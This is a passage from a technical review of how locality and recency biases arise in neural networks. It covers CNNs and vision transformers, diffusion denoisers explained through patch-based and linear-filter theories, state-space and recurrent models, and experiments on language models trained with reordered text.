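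The largest NFNet that Smith and colleagues trained reached 90.3% on ImageNet after about 110,000 core-hours of pre-training on Google's TPU-v4 chips, and 90.4% with extra augmentation in the final round of training. They compare it with three transformers that other groups had pre-trained on 3 billion images. Two scored 90.2% and 90.3%, at an estimated 120,000 and 130,000 core-hours. The third scored 90.45% but would have taken about 280,000. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that NFNets suit this type of chip particularly well, so the relative training times might differ on other hardware.

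*A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) supports the same point. It reports that ConvNeXt, the CNN discussed earlier, competes well with transformers such as Swin, which restrict attention to local windows.

As computation grew, the error of Smith and colleagues' CNNs on held-out images kept falling along a straight line on logarithmic axes. In the kernel model, error levels off when a restriction doesn't fit the target. The CNNs' error didn't level off, so their restriction to local connections was at least not a serious mismatch.

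### Image models in 2026

In the conference talk *How Transformers Finally Ate Vision* (AI Engineer, 2026), the researcher Isaac Robinson says that plain vision transformers have become the usual starting point for large image models. He credits large-scale pre-training and the fast attention software that developers wrote for language models. The talk is one practitioner's view rather than a controlled comparison, and the published notes correct several of its stronger claims.

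Robinson describes a series of designs that put locality back in and then removed it. Swin limits attention to windows and shifts them from layer to layer so that information can cross their borders. Hiera came from removing a transformer's many built-in visual assumptions one at a time and training the network to learn the missing structure by reconstructing hidden parts of images. The Segment Anything models, which outline objects, went from a plain transformer to Hiera and then, in SAM3, to a heavily pre-trained backbone (the part that turns an image into features). The DINOv3 collection of pre-trained models still includes CNNs, in the form of ConvNeXt versions.

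Locality still saves computation on large images. Doubling an image's width and height requires 16 times as much computation with full attention, but only 4 times as much with convolution or fixed-size attention windows. This matters on small devices, so MobileSAM uses a hybrid of convolution and attention.

On small datasets, CNNs have a clear lead when networks start from random weights, as in the first row of the table above, but pre-training can remove that lead. Dosovitskiy and colleagues pre-trained networks on JFT-300M, then tested them on 19 tasks with 1,000 training images each. The largest transformer averaged 77.6% and the BiT ResNet 76.3%. During pre-training, the transformer had already learned from other photographs much of what is built into a CNN.

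### Where trained transformers look

Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far attention reaches in a trained vision transformer. Each attention layer has several heads, which compute separate weighted averages. For each head, the researchers averaged the distance between a token and the tokens it draws on, weighting each distance by attention.

In the lowest layers, some attention heads attended to most of the image, while others attended only to nearby patches. Attention distance grew with depth, and most heads in the second half of the network attended widely across the image. Short-range heads were less pronounced when a ResNet came before the transformer, which suggests that they serve a similar function to early convolutional layers. During training, nearby patches also came to have similar position embeddings.

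Removing the position codes lowered accuracy only from 64.2% to 61.4% in a test with five labelled images per class. Like the BagNet results, this suggests that the contents of the squares matter much more than their arrangement. But the squares may not contribute separately, since attention can compare the contents of distant squares even without position codes.

Huang, Kotar and colleagues (2024), in *Are ViTs as global as we think?*, measured which pixels most affect the centre of each layer. Before training, the output of the attention step depended almost evenly on the whole image, apart from the central patches. After training, it depended mostly on nearby pixels, and the receptive fields grew with depth roughly as in a CNN. But transformers have shortcuts that carry each token's values to the same position in the next layer. When the measurement included these shortcuts, the network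 was strongly local even before training, so some of the locality in trained transformers is built in.

### How attention can learn which patches belong together

*Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure* (Jelassi, Sander and Li, 2022) proves that a simplified transformer trained by gradient descent can find groups of related patches. The artificial images have $D$ patches, divided into groups of $C$. In one randomly chosen group, every patch contains a fixed pattern $w^*$ multiplied by the label, $+1$ or $-1$. Patches in the other groups contain noise and occasionally the pattern with a random sign. These misleading patches outnumber the informative ones, so adding up all the patches does not give the label.

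The network computes

$$F(X) = \sum_i \sigma\Big(D \sum_j S_{ij}\, \langle v, X_j\rangle\Big).$$

Here $v$ is a pattern detector, $\langle v, X_j\rangle$ is its response to patch $j$, and $S_{ij}$ is the attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$. Attention depends only on the positions. The function $\sigma$ is mainly an odd power, such as a cube, so large sums count disproportionately. Training goes through four steps:

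1. The detector changes faster than the attention at first, and $v$ grows in the direction of $w^*$.
2. Progress stalls, because a position still gives equal attention to all the others. The network is little more than a sum over all patches, and the misleading ones dominate.
3. The attention weights start to change. Patches in the informative group all have the same sign, so averaging them gives a large sum, which $\sigma$ amplifies. Patches from different groups agree only by chance. Gradient descent therefore increases attention within groups much faster than between them.
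4. The informative group now stands out from the rest. The detector grows again, and the error approaches zero.

The network learns which patches belong in the same group, and it learns locality only if those patches are adjacent. Jelassi and colleagues illustrated this on CIFAR-100 by cutting the images into blocks and rearranging the blocks in the same way in every image. Two CNNs did much worse when the blocks were small, but a transformer with 2 by 2 patches did equally well at every block size. The transformer's position codes seemed to have no spatial pattern until the researchers undid the rearrangement and saw that patches from the same neighbourhood had similar codes.

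Making attention depend only on position is a strong simplification, but it may be close to how transformers work in practice. On ImageNet, a small transformer with this restriction scored 68.9%, compared with 71.9% for the ordinary version.

### Local filters in fully connected networks

Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) found in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* that a fully connected network can develop local filters without patches or a special penalty. They generated 28-by-28-pixel images by passing smooth random patterns through a function that pushes values towards two extremes, which creates sharp edges. They trained the network to distinguish images with short-range correlations from those with longer-range ones.

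The network was more than 98% accurate. About half of its 100 hidden units ended up with large weights only in a small region of the input, while the others learned wave-like patterns that extended across the image. In related experiments, the small regions together covered the whole input, and the filters resembled those of a CNN trained on the same task.

Ingrosso and Goldt then replaced the images with Gaussian ones that had exactly the same correlations between pixels. Accuracy was only slightly lower, but no local filters appeared. Local correlations are therefore not enough to produce them. In a simplified model with one unit, the local filters came from relationships among four pixels at a time that pairwise correlations do not determine. Gaussian data lack these relationships.

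Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, revised this condition. They derived an equation for the early training of a single ReLU unit with weights $w$:

$$\frac{2}{\tau}\frac{dw}{dt} = \varphi\!\left(\frac{\Sigma_1 w}{\sqrt{\langle \Sigma_1 w, w\rangle}}\right) - (\Sigma_0+\Sigma_1)\,w,$$

where $\tau$ sets the speed of learning, and $\Sigma_0$ and $\Sigma_1$ contain the covariances of the short-range and long-range images. The second term limits the size of the weights. The first determines their shape by applying $\varphi$ separately at each position, to the correlation between that pixel and the unit's weighted sum.

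For Gaussian pixels, $\varphi$ is a straight line, so a correlation of 0.8 has exactly eight times the effect of a correlation of 0.1. For pixels that are always $+1$ or $-1$, the ratio is about ten. Positions that already have larger weights then grow disproportionately, along with their correlated neighbours, and the weights concentrate in a single bump.

Whether local filters form therefore depends on how the values of a single pixel are distributed, not simply on whether the data are Gaussian. Lufkin and colleagues predict that no local filters form for a broad class of non-Gaussian data called elliptical distributions, such as Gaussian images that each have a different random contrast. They report that simulations with many units support their predictions.

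Ingrosso and Goldt note that FCNs trained on photographs have needed extra measures to develop local connections, such as pruning (removing weights) or a penalty like Neyshabur's β-LASSO. Bachmann and colleagues found that first-layer filters became more local as the pre-training set grew, but only with augmentation. Without it, the filters had almost no visible structure even after pre-training on all 12 million images.

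### A substitute for data, or the right assumption?

These results can be read as evidence that locality only substitutes for data, since transformers and Mixer approach or match CNNs after enough pre-training, and even an FCN improves greatly. They could also mean that locality was the right assumption, because networks built without it relearn it.

The two readings are compatible. A network should be able to learn a correct assumption from enough examples, so building it in should stop making a difference, while building in an incorrect one should eventually hold the network back. With 4 billion images, CNNs and transformers reached almost the same accuracy, which is consistent with locality being a correct or harmless assumption. This result is weaker evidence of how much locality is needed, because a deep CNN can also combine distant pixels and every transformer in that comparison starts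 from patches.

Transformers that learn local attention do not necessarily owe their accuracy to it. Many heads in a trained transformer attend across the whole image, and the local ones might be a by-product of correlations between neighbouring pixels. Jelassi and colleagues prove that, for their own artificial task, a transformer can classify new images almost perfectly even though its position codes match none of the correct groups. They also trained a transformer on patches of pure Gaussian noise, labelled by a convolutional rule, and it reached a low test error without learning the rule's spatial structure.

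Testing whether learned locality matters requires an intervention, such as preventing heads from becoming local during training and measuring how much accuracy falls. The drop might be larger on new tasks than on the original one. In Jelassi and colleagues' model, a network that has learned the groups can adapt to a new pattern with a number of examples that grows as a power of $\log D$, whereas a method without information about the groups needs a number that grows as a power of $D$.

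## Image generators: where their local processing comes from

To train a diffusion model, a program adds random noise to photographs, and a network called the denoiser learns to recover the clean image at every noise level. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the denoiser repeatedly, removing a little noise each time. As in next-token prediction, the target is part of the data, so if each pixel depends mainly on nearby pixels, the denoiser can recover it mainly from the nearby part of the noisy image.

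The training objective has a known best solution, which creates a puzzle. Let $x$ be an image with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(n)}$ be the training images. The denoiser with the smallest mean squared error is

$$D(x) = \sum_i w_i\, x^{(i)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-\|x-x^{(i)}\|^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\|x-x^{(j)}\|^2/2\sigma^2}}.$$

This ideal denoiser averages the training images and gives the most weight to those closest to $x$. Suppose the squared distance to the nearest training image is 10 less than the squared distance to the next. At $\sigma = 1$, the nearest image has 148 times the weight of the next, and at $\sigma = 0.5$ it has about 485 million times the weight. Each step also moves $x$ towards the image with the most weight, which increases that weight. Generation therefore ends with an exact copy of a training image. Real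 diffusion models usually produce new images, so their denoisers must differ from this formula.

### Patches instead of whole images

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, attribute the difference to two properties of CNNs: locality and equivariance. A network is equivariant if shifting its input shifts its output by the same amount. Weight sharing produces equivariance, except near the edges of the image. They worked out which denoiser has the smallest error under both restrictions. Its output at pixel $q$ is

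$$D_q(x) = \sum_p w_p\, p_0, \qquad w_p \propto e^{-\|x_{\Omega_q} - p\|^2/2\sigma^2},$$

where $x_{\Omega_q}$ is the noisy patch around $q$. The sum covers every patch $p$ of that size, from any position in any training image, and $p_0$ is the central pixel of $p$. The formula is the ideal denoiser again, applied to each patch separately. It uses the training images directly, so there are no weights to train.

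In this theory, a denoiser with equivariance alone can generate only shifted copies of training images. With locality alone, it can produce new images because distant parts of the picture can follow different training images, but each patch can match only training patches from the same position. With both restrictions, any training patch can appear anywhere in the picture.

Kamb and Ganguli prove that if generation converges, the result is a mosaic in which every pixel equals the central pixel of the training patch that best matches the area around that pixel. Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and uses 3 by 3 patches. The only requirement for a generated image is then that each pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide meet this requirement, and there are nearly five million such patterns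 in an image 32 pixels wide whose edges wrap around.

*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the theory to images whose pixels take one of a fixed set of values. It attributes the benefit of locality to the smaller number of patterns the denoiser has to match. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has about $10^{236}$ possible patterns, while a 3 by 3 patch has 512. A small training set can include all 512 patches, but only a tiny fraction of the possible images.

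### How well the patch formula predicts trained networks

Kamb and Ganguli chose the patch size at each noise level to match trained networks, because the theory does not determine it. The chosen size shrinks as the noise falls, to less than about five pixels in the late steps. They then gave the formula and the networks the same starting noise and compared the resulting images using $r^2$, which is 1 for a perfect prediction.

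The networks were a ResNet and a U-Net, which is a CNN that first shrinks the grid of positions and then enlarges it. For versions without attention, the median $r^2$ was between 0.89 and 0.96 on four datasets of small images. The formula also reproduced some of the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. A patch only a few pixels wide doesn't show how many legs the rest of the picture already has.

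One of these results required dropping equivariance. On CelebA, which contains roughly aligned portraits, patches from the same position predicted the U-Net's output better than patches from anywhere. The U-Net's receptive field covers the whole image, so its output can depend on a pixel's position, determined by the distance to the edges. Similarly, in the classification experiments, separate weights helped on CelebA but not on CIFAR-10.

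The formula is less accurate for networks with attention. For a U-Net with attention layers trained on CIFAR-10, the formula's median $r^2$ was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the ideal denoiser. Many of the network's images looked like the mosaic with a coherent object carved out of it. Local patches thus explain part of what this network does, but attention makes distant parts of the image somewhat more consistent with each other.

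### Local sensitivity without convolution

*Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) disputes that the architecture causes the locality. A U-Net can usually use the whole image, so its architecture doesn't force it to rely on patches five pixels wide. Diffusion transformers also generate new images, although their attention can connect any two positions.

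Their alternative starts with the best linear denoiser, in which every output pixel is a weighted sum of input pixels. Engineers know it as the Wiener filter. For data with mean zero, and leaving out a scaling factor, it is

$$W = U\,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{\lambda_i^2}{\lambda_i^2+\sigma^2}\right)U^\top.$$

The columns of $U$ are the principal components of the training images, which are patterns whose strengths are uncorrelated, and $\lambda_i^2$ is the variance of the $i$-th pattern. The filter splits the noisy image into these patterns, shrinks each one according to how much of it is noise, and adds them up. A pattern with 100 times the variance of the noise keeps 99% of its strength, and one with a hundredth of the variance keeps 1%.

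Row $q$ of $W$, which Lukoianov and colleagues call the sensitivity field, shows how much each input pixel affects output pixel $q$. At very low noise, the filter keeps every pattern, and each output pixel depends only on the input pixel at the same position. At higher noise, the filter keeps only broad patterns, so each output pixel averages over a wider area. Noise falls during generation, so these patches shrink even though the filter has no convolutional layers.

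The filter can be narrow even when distant pixels are correlated with the one to be restored, because they add little information once the nearer ones are known. In the woodland photographs described earlier, power fell roughly as the inverse square of spatial frequency. If power fell exactly this way, the sensitivity would decline roughly exponentially with distance, over a length proportional to $\sigma$.

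Lukoianov and colleagues compared this filter with trained networks in three ways.

On CIFAR-10, a U-Net and a diffusion transformer had similar sensitivity fields at the centre of the image, and both resembled the filter's. This is evidence that convolution is not the cause of their local processing, although transformers also have some built-in locality, as described earlier.

On CelebA-HQ, a set of centred faces, the fields varied with the position of the output pixel and followed correlations across the face, such as those between the eyes, so they were not simply local. A convolutional U-Net had learned these long-range correlations because they were in the data.

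The third test changed the data deliberately. Lukoianov and colleagues added a faint letter W to every CIFAR-10 image, in the same place but in a random colour, and trained a new U-Net. The sensitivity field of the central pixel took on the shape of the W once the noise was low enough. According to the linear theory, the share of the W that passes through the filter is

$$\frac{\gamma^2 N}{\gamma^2 N + 3\sigma^2},$$

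where $\gamma$ is the strength of the letter and $N$ the number of pixels in it. If the W covers 200 pixels, a strength of only 0.1 gives a share of 73% at $\sigma = 0.5$. A pattern can be faint at every pixel and still stand out from the noise when the filter combines all of them.

They also dropped equivariance from Kamb and Ganguli's formula and replaced its square patches with sets of pixels chosen from the filter, using a different set for each output pixel. The table gives the $r^2$ between each method's images and those of a trained U-Net without attention. A negative value means the method does worse than always predicting the average.

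| Method | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal denoiser | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Square patches | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Linear filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Patches chosen by the filter | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| A second U-Net with different starting weights | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Patches chosen from the data predict the network best on all three datasets, and adding equivariance did not help. But the values for square patches are far below those Kamb and Ganguli report, so the numbers depend heavily on the networks and settings. The CIFAR-10 column is especially uncertain, because the linear filter has no settings to tune, yet it scores 0.41 here and 0.67 in another of Lukoianov and colleagues' tests. On MNIST, even the best method predicts the network far less well than a second U-Net does, so pixel covariances leave out much of what these networks learn.

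### When a local denoiser is enough

Hu and colleagues study which noise levels allow a denoiser to be local without losing anything important. Borrowing a term from physics, they say two data distributions are in the same phase if local operations can turn each into the other. Generation begins in a phase that resembles pure noise and ends in one that resembles the data. Local denoisers work well enough within each phase but fail around a narrow transition between them.

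Kamb and Ganguli's black image and white image show why the middle is difficult. Let black be −1 and white +1, in images of 32 by 32 pixels, and guess the colour from the average of the noisy values:

| Noise $\sigma$ | Correct guesses from a 3 by 3 patch | Correct guesses from the whole image |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51% | 63% |
| 10 | 62% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 99.9% | Nearly 100% |

Even the whole image gives little information at the highest noise levels, while a small patch is enough at the lowest. At levels in between, a denoiser can determine the colour from the whole image but not from a patch. A denoiser restricted to small patches therefore guesses the colour separately in different places and produces a mosaic.

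Hu and colleagues suggest saving computation by using small local networks for most of the process and a global network only near the transition. For a generator, however, departing from the training distribution is not always a failure, because the same errors that produce three-legged trousers also produce images that were not in the training set.

### Attention in diffusion transformers

If locality helps a generator learn from limited data, adding it to a transformer should help most when data are scarce. *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers* (2024) supports this prediction. Diffusion transformers with more local attention generalized better, and restricting some layers to local windows improved generalization. With less training data, the restriction could also improve image quality on CelebA, ImageNet and LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes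 and objects. The results depended on which layers were restricted and on the size of the windows. Because the experiment changed the attention itself, it is stronger evidence that locality helps than a correlation would be.

In *How Do DiTs Denoise?*, Kang, Chen and Cheng (2026) tested which parts of an image a trained transformer needs. They gave it only selected patches, added more in order of importance, and measured how quickly the error approached its full-image level. They ranked the patches by distance, by the network's average sensitivity, by pixel covariance, or by a trained network's attention on the particular image.

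The error fell rapidly with more patches, and the network needed more of them at higher noise. At high noise, ranking patches by distance did as well as attention or better, particularly on ImageNet. At low noise, attention to the particular image was clearly best with 32 patches. A fixed neighbourhood is a good approximation for noisy images, but when details are visible, the useful patches depend on what the picture shows. Neither square patches nor a single covariance matrix can capture this, because both select the same positions in every image.

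Patches chosen by the attention of a model with 131 million weights were also useful to one with 459 million. This is consistent with Lukoianov and colleagues' view that the data determine which context is informative, although both models were transformers of the same family.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

The accounts partly explain different things. Kamb and Ganguli's formula predicts what a denoiser generates once its patches are fixed, and the covariance predicts which pixels those patches should include. Lukoianov and colleagues' most accurate method combines the two. In *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026) write both methods as members of one family of formulas. When they gave pixels different weights instead of only including or excluding them, every method they tested on CIFAR-10 came closer to a trained network. Square patches improved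 the most, probably because patches derived from data or from trained networks were already closer to the best choice.

They do conflict over why trained networks are local. The transformer and the W experiment show that convolution is neither necessary nor sufficient for local sensitivity. But the data cannot be the whole explanation, because the ideal denoiser depends on the same data and only copies it. The linear filter avoids copying because it is restricted to being linear. Something in a real network or its training must also prevent it from reaching the ideal solution.

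Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, showed how much the architecture matters by training different U-Nets on the same 1,000 CelebA faces:

- With three pooling layers, the usual setting, the U-Net generated new and fairly realistic faces.
- With four, which enlarge the receptive field, it mostly copied training images.
- With two, the faces were badly distorted.
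- With three pooling layers but fewer channels, the faces were blurred, although the receptive field was the same.

The covariance of the training images was identical in all four cases, so it cannot explain the differences. Receptive field size cannot explain all of them either. Levine and Weiss also trained fully connected networks, which copied the training images when their hidden layers had 1,000 units but not when they had 500 or 100. Limited capacity can therefore prevent copying even in a network with no locality, though the smaller networks lost detail. The training set was tiny and the comparison was mainly visual, so the results show that architecture can matter, but not how much it matters in large models.

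Niedoba et al. (2025) offer an explanation that fits most of this evidence in *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*. They suggest that networks learn local operations because these come close to meeting the training objective over much of the training distribution. Local operations work well because the data has local dependence, and the limits of the network and its training make them easier to learn than a lookup of whole images.

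Shuffling the pixels of every training image in the same way would help separate the two influences. The covariances would change only in order, so the linear filter would generate the same images once the shuffle was reversed. A transformer that treats each pixel as a token and learns its position codes should also be unaffected. If a U-Net did much worse, as CNN classifiers do on shuffled photographs, the difference would show how much its performance depends on how well its connections match the data.

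## Recurrent networks: tests on text and on artificial languages

A recurrent network's receptive field is the entire past, but recent inputs still influence the network more than older ones. The reason is easiest to see in a network whose state is a single number.

### Why older inputs fade

Suppose the network multiplies its state by a constant $a$ at every step and adds the new input $x_t$ with weight $b$:

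$$h_t = a\,h_{t-1} + b\,x_t.$$

Substituting the same formula for $h_{t-1}$, then for $h_{t-2}$ and so on, gives

$$h_t = b\,x_t + a\,b\,x_{t-1} + a^2 b\,x_{t-2} + \dots$$

An input from $T$ steps ago therefore has $a^T$ times the influence of the current one. With $a = 0.9$ and $T = 50$, this factor is about 0.005. With $a = 0.99$, the factor is still 0.61 after 50 steps, but falls to 0.007 after 500. If $a$ is greater than 1, the influence of old inputs grows instead of fading ($1.1^{50}$ is about 117), and the state soon becomes unmanageably large. If $a$ is 1, the network keeps a running total of its inputs and can never clear it.

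The factor $a^T$ also slows learning, because it appears in the gradient that adjusts how the network treats an input from $T$ steps ago. An error at the end of a passage therefore barely changes how the network handles the beginning. In a network with a nonlinear update, a product of $T$ derivatives replaces $a^T$ and usually shrinks or grows in much the same way.

The state of an actual recurrent network contains many numbers, which can decay at different rates. A mixture of fast and slow exponentials can approximate a power law over a limited range of distances, so the network can partly capture the power-law decay of dependence in text.

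The LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent design from 1997, computes the multiplier afresh at every step. Each number in its memory follows

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t,$$

where $g_t$ is the new content, and the gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current input and the network's previous output. Fifty steps with $f_t = 0.999$ preserve 95% of the memory, while a single step with $f_t = 0.01$ erases nearly all of it. The network can thus keep a piece of information until it is needed and then discard it. But $f_t$ never quite reaches 1, so keeping something for thousands of steps requires gates extremely close to 1.

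S4 belongs to a newer family, the state-space models. It has no nonlinear function between steps, so each layer is equivalent to a convolution with a filter as long as the sequence. Its multipliers are fixed after training, and its designers chose starting values that make the filter decay slowly. Mamba, a later state-space model, lets the multiplier depend on the token:

$$h_t = e^{\Delta_t A}\,h_{t-1} + \Delta_t\,b_t\,x_t.$$

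Here $A$ is a negative number, and the network computes $\Delta_t$ and $b_t$ from the current token. With $A = -1$, a $\Delta_t$ of 0.01 keeps 99% of the state and gives the new token very little weight. A $\Delta_t$ of 3 keeps 5% of the state and gives the new token 300 times as much weight.

### Recency in state-space models

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, proved that these refinements do not remove the exponential decay. In a layer of S4, Mamba or several related designs, the influence of an input at step $s$ on the output at step $t$ is at most of order

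$$e^{-\kappa(t-s)},$$

where $\kappa$ is proportional to $\ln(1/A_{\max})$ and $A_{\max}$ is the largest multiplier at any step. The theorem alone does not imply a short memory. If $A_{\max}$ is 0.9999, an input can keep 90% of its influence for 1,000 steps.

Wang and colleagues measured Mamba models of several sizes and found that the influence of earlier inputs declined exponentially with distance, both before and throughout training. An untrained network has seen no data, so at least part of this bias toward recent inputs comes from the architecture and its initial parameter values.

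They also trained networks to classify CIFAR-10 images presented one pixel at a time, row by row. Adding noise to the last 32 of the 1,024 pixels, which form the bottom row, reduced Mamba's accuracy from 67.4% to 12.6%, close to guessing. Noise in the top row reduced it only to 65.8%. A transformer was more sensitive to the top row, and its accuracy fell from 58.0% to 44.7% with noise there and to 53.5% with noise in the bottom row. The bottom row of a photograph is unlikely to be so much more informative than the top, so Mamba's bias toward recent inputs did not suit this task.

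In a test on text, researchers hid a false statement in a long document and asked two language models to retrieve it. Mistral-7B, a transformer, did about equally well wherever the statement was. Mamba-Codestral-7B did worse when the statement was near the beginning. The models' training data also differed, so architecture may not be the only cause.

For ordinary text, it may still be roughly right to assume that recent tokens matter most. Wang and colleagues note that decay does not worsen language models' average prediction error and helps them handle passages longer than those in training. Most tokens depend mainly on recent ones, so the average error can be low even if the model has lost a fact from the first page.

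Adding layers extends a state-space model's reach, as it does in a CNN. With contexts of 8,192 tokens, deeper Mamba models predicted text better than shallow ones, but only up to a point. Each layer also averages over tokens, which makes them more alike. Wang and colleagues countered both this averaging and the bias toward recent tokens by fixing one of the state's multipliers at 1, to preserve the past, and another at 0, to keep the current token separate. On a task of looking up one of 256 pairs from earlier in the sequence, this raised a four-layer Mamba's accuracy from 33.5% to 81.6%. *Block-Biased Mamba for Long-Range Sequence Processing* (2025) reports that other changes to Mamba improved its results on long sequences without harming its performance on language. Designers can therefore considerably weaken a model's bias toward recent tokens while keeping it recurrent.

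### Reordered English

If networks benefit from local dependence in text, they should find text harder to learn when related words are farther apart. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, ran experiments of this kind to answer a different question. Noam Chomsky and others had argued that language models learn languages that are impossible for humans just as easily as possible ones. Kallini and colleagues altered an English training set in several ways and trained GPT-2, a small transformer, from scratch on each version:

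- A new random order for the tokens of every sentence.
- A fixed order for each sentence length, so that all ten-token sentences undergo the same rearrangement.
- Fixed rearrangements within windows of 3, 5 or 10 tokens.
- Every second token first, followed by the rest.
- Reversal of the whole sentence or of its last part.
- Normal order, but with the marker that shows whether a verb is singular or plural moved four tokens or four words further on.

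The models' perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, was highest on the random orders, lower on the fixed orders for whole sentences, and lower still on the windows. Smaller windows gave lower perplexity, and windows of three came close to normal English, as did taking every second token first.

Reversed English was only slightly harder to learn than the original. Reversal makes every sentence unnatural but keeps the distances between words the same, so this result is what one would expect if distance matters more than naturalness. Moving the verb marker hardly changed overall perplexity, but it made the marker itself harder to predict, especially when its position depended on counting words rather than tokens.

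Kallini and colleagues attribute the pattern to information locality, the tendency for words that predict each other to be close together. They suggest that GPT-2 favours such text because it learns by predicting each token from the tokens before it. GPT-2 is not recurrent, so this preference does not require recurrence.

*Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) extended the tests to nine languages and disputed that language models can distinguish possible languages from impossible ones. That dispute is mostly separate from locality, since reversed English is an impossible language but keeps related words as close together as they are in English.

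### Less local or simply more random

The version of English that puts each sentence's words in a new random order is the hardest to learn and the least informative about locality. Ten different words can be arranged in 3.6 million ways, so the shuffling can add up to 22 bits of entropy to a ten-word sentence. No model can predict that randomness, however well it handles distant words, so a higher perplexity is inevitable and does not show that the model had trouble learning.

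The fixed rearrangements avoid this problem. *Anything Goes?* (2025) points out that another fixed function can restore the original sentences. Each altered sentence is as probable as its original, so the entropy of the language is unchanged, and a perfect model would have the same average loss on both versions. Any extra loss on the altered version must come from learning or from the limits of the model.

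Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests with larger models in *Scaling Makes It Possible*. The table shows how much higher the perplexity was than on normal English. The number after each model name is its number of weights, in billions.

| Alteration | GPT-2 (0.1) | Llama 3.2 (1) | Llama 3.2 (3) | Qwen2.5 (0.5) | Qwen2.5 (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every second token first | 30% | 17% | 15% | 13% | 10% |
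| Fixed order for each length | 58% | 39% | 37% | 22% | 17% |
| New random order | 84% | 88% | 92% | 34% | 39% |

Within each family, the gap shrank for the fixed rearrangements and grew for the random ones. Jia and colleagues say this is because larger models rely more on meaning, which random shuffling destroys. A simpler explanation is entropy. A better model can learn a fixed rule but cannot predict a random order, and it gains more from the normal order of English.

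The effect of size is less certain than the table suggests. The larger models had already learned from a lot of ordinary text before Jia and colleagues trained them on the altered versions. Within the Qwen family, the gap for fixed orders stayed at about 22% from 0.5 to 7 billion weights and fell only at 14 billion.

### Measuring local entropy

Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, put a number on how local a language is. Their *m*-local entropy is the average uncertainty about the next symbol for someone who knows only the $m-1$ symbols before it:

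$$H_m = -\sum_{c} P(c) \sum_{y} P(y \mid c)\,\log P(y \mid c).$$

The first sum covers every possible sequence $c$ of $m-1$ symbols, and the second covers every possible next symbol $y$. Suppose a long text consists of two random bits repeated over and over, such as 010101 or 111111. The 2-local entropy is one bit because the previous bit alone doesn't help predict the next one, while the 3-local entropy is zero because the previous two bits determine it.

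Someya and colleagues made 124 versions of a corpus of about 200,000 newspaper sentences, using only reversible rearrangements that preserve sentence length. Total entropy and entropy per symbol were therefore the same in every version. The 4-local entropy was 2.92 for the original text and 2.98 for its reversal. It rose to 3.68 when they rearranged tokens within windows of three, 4.03 within windows of seven, and 4.60 across whole sentences. They trained a one-layer LSTM and a four-layer transformer on each version.

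Both networks had a higher loss on versions with higher local entropy. In a linear fit, 4-local entropy accounted for 92.2% of the variation in the LSTM's loss and 91.5% in the transformer's. This is good evidence that the networks learn more easily when nearby words predict the next one, since overall entropy cannot explain the differences. The LSTM's higher percentage does not show that it is more sensitive to local entropy, because the percentage measures how closely the losses follow a line rather than its slope.

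The rearrangements changed more than local entropy. With a fixed order for each sentence length, a model must learn a separate rule for every length, and a model reading from left to right does not know the length until the sentence ends. Some of the difficulty may come from the number of rules. Someya and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and does not identify the mechanism.

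Someya and colleagues' second experiment used artificial languages generated by probabilistic finite-state automata. Such an automaton is always in one of a fixed number of states. At each step it either stops or emits a symbol and moves to another state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. They generated 225 automata with 16 to 32 states and 32 to 64 symbols, and trained the networks on 20,000 strings from each.

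The local entropy of these languages can be calculated exactly. The languages differ in overall entropy, which is the loss that no model could avoid, so Someya and colleagues subtracted it from each network's loss and compared the excess. This is a weaker control than keeping overall entropy constant, because more random languages may also take more examples to learn.

Higher local entropy again went with higher excess loss, but the correlation was weaker. Grouping the automata by number of states and symbols gave nine groups. Across these groups, the correlation between 4-local entropy and excess loss ranged from 0.12 to 0.70 for the LSTM and from 0.39 to 0.85 for the transformer, and it was higher for the transformer in every group. The LSTM also had a lower excess loss than the transformer. A recurrent network updates a state one symbol at a time, much as the automaton does, which may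 have made these languages easier for the LSTM.

These experiments provide no evidence that the recurrent network is more sensitive to local entropy than the transformer. This is consistent with the decay of influence in recurrent networks, because most of the tests involved contexts of a few symbols within single sentences or short strings, and an LSTM can easily preserve information over such distances.

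### Rules that skip over sounds

Elsner and Black (2026), in *Sub-regular inductive biases in a phonological transformer*, tested distance more directly. They invented rules about sounds that change a letter in a Spanish word if another letter comes before it. In one rule the two letters had to be adjacent, and in others they were further apart. Each rule fully determines the correct output, so randomness cannot explain why one rule is harder than another.

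They compared ByT5, a transformer that reads text byte by byte, with three versions that had received extra training on different families of artificial rules. All four needed the fewest examples to learn the adjacent rule, and they needed more as the fixed distance grew. ByT5 had already learned from a large collection of multilingual text, so its preference may come partly from that text rather than from its architecture alone.

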